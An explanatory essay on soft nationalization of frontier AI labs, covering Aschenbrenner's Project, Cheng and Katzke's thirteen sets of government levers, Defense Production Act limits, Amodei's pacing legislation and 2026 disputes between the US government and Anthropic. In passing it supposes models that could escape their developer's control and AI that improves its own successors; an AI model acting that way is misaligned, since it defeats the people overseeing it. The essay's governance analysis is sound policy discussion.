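# Soft nationalization of frontier AI labs as an alternative to government equity stakes

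## What soft nationalization means and where the idea came from

Soft nationalization is a process in which a government extends its control over a private company step by step, without taking full ownership. A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier labs largely decide for themselves whether to train a stronger model, when to release it, how well to guard it against theft and when to shut it down. A mistake in one of these safety-critical decisions could cause large-scale harm. Soft nationalization is one way a government could gain a say in them without owning the lab.

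Under total nationalization, the state takes full ownership and control of a company or industry. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) supports this approach, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Under soft nationalization, the owners keep the company, and the government uses policy levers such as reporting duties, licences, security clearances and contracts. An equity stake gives the government ordinary shares, with part of the profits and usually votes. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would claim 50 percent of every "systemically important" AI company. A golden share is a special share, often worth almost no money, that lets the government veto a listed set of company decisions.

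Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research institute, set out the idea of soft nationalization for AI in an August 2024 essay. They wrote it partly to argue against a forecast published two months earlier.

### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would end up leading the development of superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. He named this effort The Project in the series' chapter on government, "IV. The Project".

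His model for how this happens is Covid. In late February 2020 almost nobody in authority took the exponential growth in cases seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. He expects a similar shift with AI. Jumps in capability in 2025 and 2026 would convince scientists first, then executives and officials. At some point there would be a frightening demonstration, perhaps of a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems on its own. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs might add to the alarm. The mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and The Project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site and a trillion-dollar computing cluster being built at record speed. Superintelligence would follow by 2030.

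Aschenbrenner did not expect the government to do this smoothly. He notes that after Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got about $6,000 for research, and the full-scale bomb effort started only in December 1941.

Situational Awareness gives several reasons why the government should be in charge, the most political of which is about who commands superintelligence. It argues that superintelligence would be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon in existence, and that a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the US government. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the holders of military power for centuries, but the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". Lab employees, who are unvetted, could also go rogue without anyone noticing.

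The argument from security is narrower and probably harder to answer. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company can withstand an all-out Chinese espionage effort. Adequate protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work inside facilities built for classified material, and physical defence of the data centers. He thinks security alone makes a government project necessary, because a lab's safety precautions do little good once a rival state is running a stolen copy.

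He argues that commercial competition would push labs to skip safety precautions during an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. A country with a lead might want to use part of it to make the systems controllable, but the labs would have to slow down together, and he doubts they would do that on their own. He also wants the government to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals, protect the computing clusters from sabotage and enforce a nonproliferation regime. Countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects would get a share of the peaceful benefits, much as the Atoms for Peace program offered civilian nuclear technology.

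Aschenbrenner considers regulation as an alternative but rejects it as too slow. He thinks rules might be enough if AI developed slowly, but an intelligence explosion would change the situation every week, while an agency takes years to carry out careful evaluations and get standards through a bureaucracy. He gives the example of deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. Someone would have to decide within days, using bad data. He admits he isn't very confident that a government project would make this decision competently, but he thinks startups would do worse.

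None of this requires the state to own the labs. Situational Awareness states that the Project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", though it might. Aschenbrenner instead expects the labs, the big cloud providers and the government to form a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts, that would work with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would fund the Project, and he suggests that key officials should need Senate confirmation, because the original Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the vice president. Civilian applications would return to private companies once the dangerous period had passed.

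### Cheng and Katzke's reply

Cheng and Katzke start from the observation that private American labs lead the field and will be among the first to build AI with transformative capabilities. They add that such AI will affect national security and the balance of power, and that the US government puts a very high priority on military and technological superiority. They conclude that the government will exert more and more control over frontier labs where national security is at stake. They expect it to use one policy lever after another as events seem to require, and they sort these levers into thirteen sets.

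Under their model, the government will not slow frontier development unless an international agreement also binds rivals such as China. It may restrain particular uses that carry a lot of risk and little advantage. Control in their sense therefore serves national security first, and promotes safety only where the two goals overlap.

They make three arguments against total nationalization. First, policymakers would fear for the American lead, because a takeover removes competitors, incentives and variety of approach, and because Washington has favored private provision since the 1980s. Second, a takeover would face practical, legal and political obstacles. When the essay appeared, Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI labs were tightly integrated with the rest of the business. Nvidia, which supplied about 80 percent of AI chips, was worth $3 trillion.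 Third, the government would probably need full ownership only as a last resort, because combinations of levers would meet its security concerns in nearly all scenarios. Only one of their illustrative scenarios includes a takeover, that of a biotech startup in 2035 whose AI makes it easy to design unusually lethal viruses.

They also insist that they are describing soft nationalization rather than advocating it. They recommend no lever and say they do not favor a national security approach to AI governance.

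The soft nationalization paper presents Aschenbrenner's The Project as a plan to consolidate and nationalize all frontier research, though it concedes in a footnote that he mentions defense contracts and voluntary agreements. It is right about consolidation, because one merged lab under one chain of command leaves no private company able to decide on a training run. But it misreads him on ownership. The paper defines total nationalization as requiring full ownership as well as control, and Aschenbrenner calls his main version "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. A joint venture under defense contract would sit towards the far end of the paper's own spectrum.

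This weakens part of the reply. The price of buying Google is not an objection to signing a contract with it. The objection about lost competition still applies, because a merger removes rivals regardless of who owns the shares. The main disagreement is over whether separate levers, applied to separate companies, can work fast enough in a crisis. Cheng and Katzke assert that these levers will nearly always be enough, but they don't address his argument about speed.

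Their claim about American distaste for state ownership also looks weaker than it did in 2024. Mulder (2026), in *The New Wave of Nationalization*, counts the current global expansion of state ownership as the fourth great wave of nationalizations in a hundred years. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, reports that Washington now owns equity stakes in 40 companies and sees them as bids for control, whereas earlier stakes were rescues. Equity stakes are still far from total nationalization, so the prediction itself may hold.

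A commenter on the essay argued that the obstacles matter only while officials treat AI as a normal technology. If the government became frightened enough, it would overcome the legal and economic difficulties and impose full nationalization or something indistinguishable from it. Cheng replied that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it. The government cares about cyber operations, weapons and keeping technology from China, and it could control those tightly with little or no ownership while regulating commercial uses more lightly. It was therefore unclear to Cheng what ownership would add, given its legal and political difficulties. Cheng also expected policymakers to take three to five years to catch up with the concerns of AI researchers and to try many measures in that time. Whether those measures succeeded would probably determine whether the government went as far as a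 takeover.

The distinction between owning and controlling is the most useful part of the exchange. Cheng's argument from timing is weaker because it relies on politics moving more slowly than technology, which is also why Aschenbrenner thinks regulation will fail.

### A term that stretches

Other commenters objected to the name. One noted that most American industries are heavily regulated, yet nobody would say that the state has softly nationalized them. Government contracts and some kinds of oversight seem too mild for the label, which might also lead people who could accept monitoring to oppose it. Another commenter wanted a clear line between industrial policy, regulation and nationalization, and found the new term more confusing than clarifying. Cheng agreed that the term fits many of the individual levers badly, especially monitoring and oversight, and defended it only as a label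 for the whole range of government involvement.

The term's meaning has since drifted further. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses "soft" nationalization for equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships, and objects to those as firmly as to outright ownership. This is nearly the opposite of the usage that contrasts soft nationalization with shareholding. Cheng and Katzke are partly responsible for the confusion, because their list of levers includes minority stakes, golden shares and even a full buyout. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) handles the problem better. It treats formal seizure as the outer edge of a continuum and examines at each point who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access and who has the final decision, all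 of which can be answered whatever the arrangement is called.

Cheng and Katzke promised a longer report for the following quarter, which might have fixed the boundaries. It was to cover the legal basis, feasibility and side effects of each lever and the circumstances in which the government would use it. The report seems never to have come out. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, published in March 2025, lists only the August essay on the subject, and neither the group's forum posts up to April 2025 nor Cheng's later ones include a sequel. The review lists researchers at LawAI and at the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body at the time, among the essay's readers, and mentions a presentation at Harvard. The group went on to work on the economics of advanced AI and on international security. The theory of soft nationalization therefore still rests on the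 August essay, which Cheng and Katzke called preliminary.

### Does the forecast feed the race?

Aschenbrenner, too, says his main claim is descriptive, but his critics do not accept this. They draw on securitization theory, a school of international relations which holds that threats become security matters through persuasion. Someone with authority declares a danger existential, the relevant audience agrees, and measures that normal politics would not allow become acceptable. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to ten dangers to humanity, from atomic weapons to the ozone hole. Sears found that where states failed to act adequately, a narrative about protecting the nation had prevailed over one about protecting humanity.

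The critics say Aschenbrenner frames AI as an issue for the nation more than for humanity as a whole. By one count, his essay series mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. The critics argue that once officials believe survival depends on being first, a pause or a joint international project becomes almost impossible to propose, and officials never feel far enough ahead to use some of their lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes they will. They recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when the American security establishment wrongly believed it was behind.

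A word count shows how an author frames a problem but very little about what governments do as a result. The framing has reached Washington. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites a congressional commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. This doesn't establish that Aschenbrenner introduced the framing there. But he repeatedly writes that "we will need the government" and prefers an earlier start to a later one, so it is hard to read his essay as description alone.

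Katzke later argued against racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the assumptions that might push the United States into a race: superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and put survival first. They argue that the same assumptions give a rival strong reasons to prevent the other side from winning, so a race raises the risk of war between great powers. It also raises the risks of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will, so verification is very valuable. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes up the argument and adds that a race would make a crisis in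 the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

This criticism also applies to soft nationalization. The Cairo Review warns that China and the United States each read the other's partial controls as proof of militarization. Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models as evidence that Washington will not let a lab's safety commitments constrain it. Beijing may see a reporting duty or a testing agreement as mobilization even if Americans consider it prudent.

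### How far AI resembles the bomb

One critic of the Manhattan Project comparison notes that electricity, steel, explosives, jet engines and computing are all essential to modern armies, but none was the subject of a Manhattan Project. Governments left most of those supply chains open and kept secret only the last few steps, where a common input becomes a weapon, though nuclear arms were an exception. On this view, whether the comparison holds depends largely on whether advanced AI is a weapon as it comes out of the data center or a kind of "intelligence on tap" that needs secret tools and data before it has military value.

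Defenders of the nuclear analogy answer that nuclear weapons and AI each have a single hard step that could be denied to an enemy, whereas electricity never did. For nuclear weapons it was isotope enrichment, and for AI it is the enormous training run and the weights it produces. This is a good argument for secrecy and supports strict protection of the weights and clusters, but a government could demand that of several competing companies without merging them.

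Ownership is another difference. A December 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post argued that the federal government was the sovereign owner of the bomb project in the 1940s but is now "a mere tenant" of the technology companies. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, distrusts such parallels in general because they tend to console, as everyone knows that the nuclear arms race turned out to be manageable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, is less critical and concludes that historical analogies can inform policy even where the technologies differ substantially.

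Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy helpful on one point, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. This point supports Aschenbrenner's argument but also weakens it, because the American nuclear chain of command, which he considers sane, gives the president sole authority to launch. Members of Congress have proposed legislation to limit that authority. Moving a decision from a chief executive to a president does not by itself mean that more than one person makes it. Gibbons also cites two experts who observe that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a general-purpose model. The harm from a release comes later, through users whom neither the lab nor the government chose, so nuclear precedent offers little help with one of the decisions a government would most want a say in.

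## Choosing a lever for each safety-critical decision

Cheng and Katzke looked well beyond nuclear weapons for precedents. Their thirteen sets of levers fall into four groups. Three sets cover management, meaning monitoring a lab, helping to run it and carrying out joint projects with it. Four cover operations, meaning what a lab develops, who its customers are, how they use the model and how much computing power the lab uses. Another four cover security, through rules on staff, research secrecy, cybersecurity and containment of the model. The last two are financial, one for shareholding and one for special taxes and limits on profit. Most sets range from light to heavy intervention.

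Someone who wants a say over a lab will usually start from a particular decision. Matched to five safety-critical decisions, the two ends of the range look roughly like this:

| Decision | Mildest lever | Precedent they cite | Strongest lever | Precedent they cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Report frontier-scale runs | None | Ban runs above a set size | US moratorium on gain-of-function research |
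| Releasing a model | Early government access and inspection | Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections | Licence for particular uses before deployment | Food and Drug Administration approval |
| Securing the weights | Report security incidents | A cybersecurity clause in defense contracts | Compulsory physical security and government red-team audits | Protection rules for nuclear sites; annual audits of federal agencies |
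| Deciding who may use it and for what | Disclose major customers, report misuse | Suspicious activity reports | Government agency as sole distributor | Energy Department management of uranium |
| Shutting it down | Human oversight of specified actions | None | Federal off switch | Stock-market circuit breakers |

Between these ends are options such as government approval of important customers, for which Cheng and Katzke cite arms export licences.

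Some of the precedents fit badly. The US moratorium on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, worked by withholding federal money from certain experiments, but frontier labs don't depend on federal grants. The Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for stated conditions, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so a licence for some uses doesn't settle whether the lab may release the model for everything else. A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices fall by a preset percentage. Nobody has an equivalent number for a model that is behaving dangerously, so an official would have to decide quickly, using evidence that the lab mostly holds. Switching off the model also wouldn't stop copies that someone has already stolen or downloaded.

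The most useful lever may therefore be one of the mild ones. Cheng and Katzke suggest permanent government liaisons inside labs, modeled on the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. Liaisons would have no decision-making power, but officials need to know what a lab is doing to use a ban or a licence sensibly, and someone based there will know more than an occasional visitor.

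### How the levers combine

In Cheng and Katzke's scenario of "medium" control, US intelligence learns in late 2029 that China has made breakthroughs in autonomous weapons, including drone swarms that fight without human intervention. The news leaks and alarms the public. The government responds with five levers:

- It expands a development partnership and requires labs to commit substantial resources to military AI.
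- It makes key researchers obtain security clearances.
- It restricts the sharing of important research with people from non-allied countries.
- It appoints its own representatives to the labs' boards.
- It introduces permits for owning or using the most advanced chips, having found that export controls did not stop smuggling.

This package is lopsided if safety is the aim, because nothing in it delays an American lab's training run for safety reasons, holds back a release or shuts a model down. The clearances and research controls help protect a lab's secrets, and the chip permits affect who can train a model at all. The new directors' job is to make sure the labs' work accelerates defense projects. In the "low" control scenario, in which researchers leave for China and Saudi Arabia, the government installs liaisons, but their first task is to identify exceptional researchers so the government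 can restrict where they work and travel. A ban on research appears only in the 2035 bioweapons scenario.

Cheng and Katzke don't claim that any of these scenarios is likely, but the scenarios' priorities follow from putting national security first. The same board seat could be used to stop a dangerous training run or to speed it up, depending on who holds it and what their instructions are.

### What the president can already order

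Some levers need no new statute. Agencies can write security rules and reporting duties into their contracts, which labs must accept to get the work. The US government has also controlled exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. If a lab has not agreed to any terms, the main instrument is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

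*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the three surviving parts of the Defense Production Act (DPA). Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers. The original act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. So the DPA gives the president no general power to seize a lab's computers or weights.

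The titles of the Defense Production Act apply to AI in very different ways, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the information-gathering power in Title VII to make labs report on their training activities, model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Republicans called even this overreach, and the order has since been rescinded.

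Title I goes much further. It lets the president require companies to fill government orders first, force a capable company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, and redirected medical supplies under the DPA during the Covid pandemic. But they have rarely used the allocation power since Korea, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

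Rozenshtein was writing in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening to use the DPA on Anthropic because the company would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Whether the DPA allows this depends on which of three things the government demands.

The government could require Anthropic to **serve the Pentagon first**, with the same product it sells to everyone. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and nobody in the dispute contested it.

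If the government told Anthropic to **drop the contractual limits on use**, the two sides would disagree about what the product is. The government would say that the weights and capabilities stay the same and only the terms of sale change. It could also cite the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Anthropic would reply that the limits are part of the service, that it sells Claude to no one without them, and that the act does not clearly let the government demand a product a company doesn't make. By default, the regulations let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein considers the question open but thinks the breadth of the allocation language somewhat favors the government.

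**Retraining the model without its safety restrictions** looks much more like making a new product. The government can point to the act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. But under the major questions doctrine, courts have grown skeptical of agencies that find vast powers in ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one of which a New York judge rejected. The comparison is limited because the FBI was relying on a weaker law. Retraining also raises a free speech problem that the second demand mostly avoids. If a company's training choices are a form of expression, the order would force it to express values it rejects.

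A good legal case may not protect a lab for long. Refusing a DPA order can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days to get. Merely threatening a DPA order may also change a company's behavior.

All three demands, however, would make a lab supply something, and two of them would remove the lab's restrictions. For safety, the government would more often want a lab to hold back. The DPA is meant to get things made, and nothing in its three titles plainly lets the president forbid a training run or a release. The allocation power comes closest, since a president could try to ration advanced chips or data-center capacity to block a particular run. But according to the Congressional Research Service, Title I requires a finding that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the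 government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. That finding would be awkward to make if the real concern were that a model is dangerous.

President Trump takes a broader view of existing law, claiming that the DPA and other national security laws already allow the government to rein in AI threats. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports this claim and experts' warning that nobody has tested such tools against frontier models.

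### A law that keeps expiring

Most DPA powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed in the autumn of 2025. Ramish, Prince and Amorosi (2025), in *Defense Production Act Lapse*, thought the loss of Title I priority ratings probably had the widest effect on government contractors. Congress later revived the powers, and in December 2025 it extended them from January 30 to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

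The next extension came in a stopgap funding law, which the president signed on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* summary shows that the law extends the DPA until the stopgap ends, on December 11, 2026 at the latest. The DPA is therefore in force in early December 2026, but it will lapse on December 11 unless Congress renews it again.

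A House bill would extend the act to September 2031 and allow the use of Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. The new condition may be modest, because the president declares national emergencies himself, but he would have to name an emergency before giving a lab orders. In the meantime, a reporting duty based on the DPA could lapse because of an unrelated budget dispute.

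### What Congress would have to add

The federal government would almost certainly need a new law to require approval of training runs, license developers, veto releases, create an off switch, or compel audits of labs that have no government contract. A lab's chief executive has made the fullest recent proposal.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded in labs, a speed limit on AI that improves its own successors, and measures to pace frontier development. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, so their role would closely resemble that of resident nuclear inspectors.

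The outline would also give the government a veto over commercial releases, internal training and internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. In June, Amodei had asked for a legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He based that proposal on aviation, where regulators inspect an aircraft before it enters service. The November version also covers training, which matters because a lab can use a dangerous model internally, or have it stolen, without ever releasing it.

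Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland still supports the power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, would rather cap the compute that labs use for AI research than wait for a model to cross a capability threshold.

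The speed limit avoids some of these judgment calls. A lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's objection that regulators can't decide about a three-month delay during a crisis, because the delay would already be the default. Someone would still have to judge which models count as significantly more capable. The effect might also be small. Lifland reports a median estimate, with wide uncertainty, that the rule would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, even if labs applied it to every incremental improvement from January 2027.

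David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while makers of small custom models can't. In October he had attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic wrote. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he objected to its threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

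Sacks has a point about the threshold, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed number that describes the frontier in one year will describe ordinary products a few years later. A second test based on company size would deal with much of this, and Anthropic's earlier framework had one. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes rules for developers who pass the computing threshold and also meet a financial test, such as more than $500 million in AI revenue. The cost argument is stronger against audits and embedded evaluators than against the veto, which mainly costs the lab whose model the government blocks. Small developers exempted by a size test may still release dangerous models, including ones that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

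Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability gives a lab a reason to be careful, but it gives the government no say in the decision. A court can only award damages afterwards, and no company could pay them for a large enough disaster. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that states should remain free to go further than Congress in most areas.

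Europe already has a version of the veto. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Europe will also be able to use liability, because its strict product liability rules start on December 9, as Constantin notes.

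The Commission's veto is narrower than Amodei's because it covers only access to the European market. The Commission would have little leverage over a lab that trained a model in the United States and used it only there, for its own research. A lab could also leave Europe and give up its sales there. The American government has jurisdiction over the companies, their staff and most of their data centers, so a US law could regulate the training run itself.

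### Staff who can leave

Even a clear law depends on the cooperation of a lab's researchers. Much of the knowledge at a frontier lab is only in their heads, such as which experiments are worth continuing or how to rescue a training run that has gone wrong. The government can give a company orders, but the researchers can resign, or do the work badly in ways an inspector would struggle to detect. Cheng and Katzke list levers against this, including travel restrictions, bans on working for rivals' organizations and, at the extreme, a form of conscription they call unprecedented, but none of these makes a reluctant researcher do good work.

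The objection is strongest against orders to build something. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of one of the company's responsible practices. People who chose an employer for its safeguards would probably be unwilling to remove them, so forced retraining might fail even if the courts allowed it. Aschenbrenner's Project would face the same difficulty if it had to merge rival labs against their researchers' wishes.

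Most safety vetoes require much less from staff. They need no special insight to hold off on starting a training run or releasing a model, and a handful of people can cut off a customer or shut a model down. Many employees might even welcome such an order. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

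This evidence is only suggestive. The signatories volunteered, and asking for tools and an international effort is not the same as endorsing a US government veto. One of them wrote that pacing works only if it is international. A stop order to a single lab could also lead its best researchers to join a competitor, at home or abroad, and continue the same work there.

Securing the weights is the exception among the five decisions because the government can't achieve it simply by ordering a lab to stop doing something. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service takes continuous, skilled work by the lab's own engineers.

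## What happened when the US government used such levers in 2026

The Pentagon was the first part of the US government to put heavy pressure on a frontier lab in 2026, and it wanted the lab to drop restrictions. By December the government had also set up a voluntary testing scheme, forced two models off the market, asked OpenAI to hold back another and persuaded six companies to sign a one-page safety pact.

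### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 that included the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei three days to accept the clause, and the company refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from the court's opinion.

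Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but the administration dropped the threat within the week. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. That designation means a supplier endangers national security, and it shuts the supplier out of some federal work. Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have left Anthropic unable to run its models, because Amazon and Google, which provide its computing, are Pentagon contractors.

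Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, found no legal basis for the wider ban and doubted the designation itself. Two procurement laws allow such a designation. Section 3252 of the defense code keeps the process entirely inside the Pentagon, gives the company no notice and restricts court review. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 provides for 30 days' notice, a chance to respond and review by the federal appeals court in Washington. Endrias and Rozenshtein argue that Congress wrote both laws with foreign suppliers such as Huawei and Kaspersky in mind. The only publicly reported earlier use was against a Swiss firm with reported Russian ties.

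Their prediction turned out half right. The Pentagon relied on both laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the judge considered it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear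 the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Every lab that updates its models has that ability, so the reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

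The government has a serious case that elected officials, and the laws they pass, should decide what the military may do, since nobody elected Anthropic's board. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Letting one vendor rule out autonomous weapons would also let another rule out something most voters want. Endrias and Rozenshtein, who are otherwise scathing, concede that a vendor able to restrict uses during an operation is a single point of failure.

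But this is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which it could have done by letting the contract lapse. (Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral observer.) The government's conduct also fits badly with an urgent threat. Hegseth allowed six more months of use, and the Wall Street Journal reported that American strikes on Iran used Anthropic's technology hours after Trump announced the ban. The next day OpenAI announced a classified contract with red lines much like Anthropic's. OpenAI's red lines may only restate existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change. If so, the two contracts differ in who can change the limits, which is what the dispute was about.

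The Pentagon's aim was dependable access to a useful tool, not safety. It used its buying power against two limits that the lab had adopted partly for safety.

### Early access without a licence

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that calls for a voluntary framework for labs to show the government their most capable models before release. Agencies had 60 days to design the framework and develop a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

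The 30 days are a compromise. A May draft would have allowed up to 90, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order's safety purpose is real but narrow. It covers models that could help attackers break into computer systems, and early access would let defenders find and fix weak points first. The section on frontier models includes no test for whether a model could help with biological weapons or escape its developer's control. It also gives officials no power to delay a release if the test results alarm them.

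Outsiders can contest little, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court and the framework was still unpublished in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it.

A clause that turned out to be very important provides that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but it doesn't stop an agency from finding that authority in another law.

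### The recall of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of cyber defense partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to both for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

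The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone within hours. It publicly objected that the same standard, applied across the industry, would stop nearly all new releases. Days earlier, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic repeated that call in its statement but asked for a fair and transparent process set by statute.

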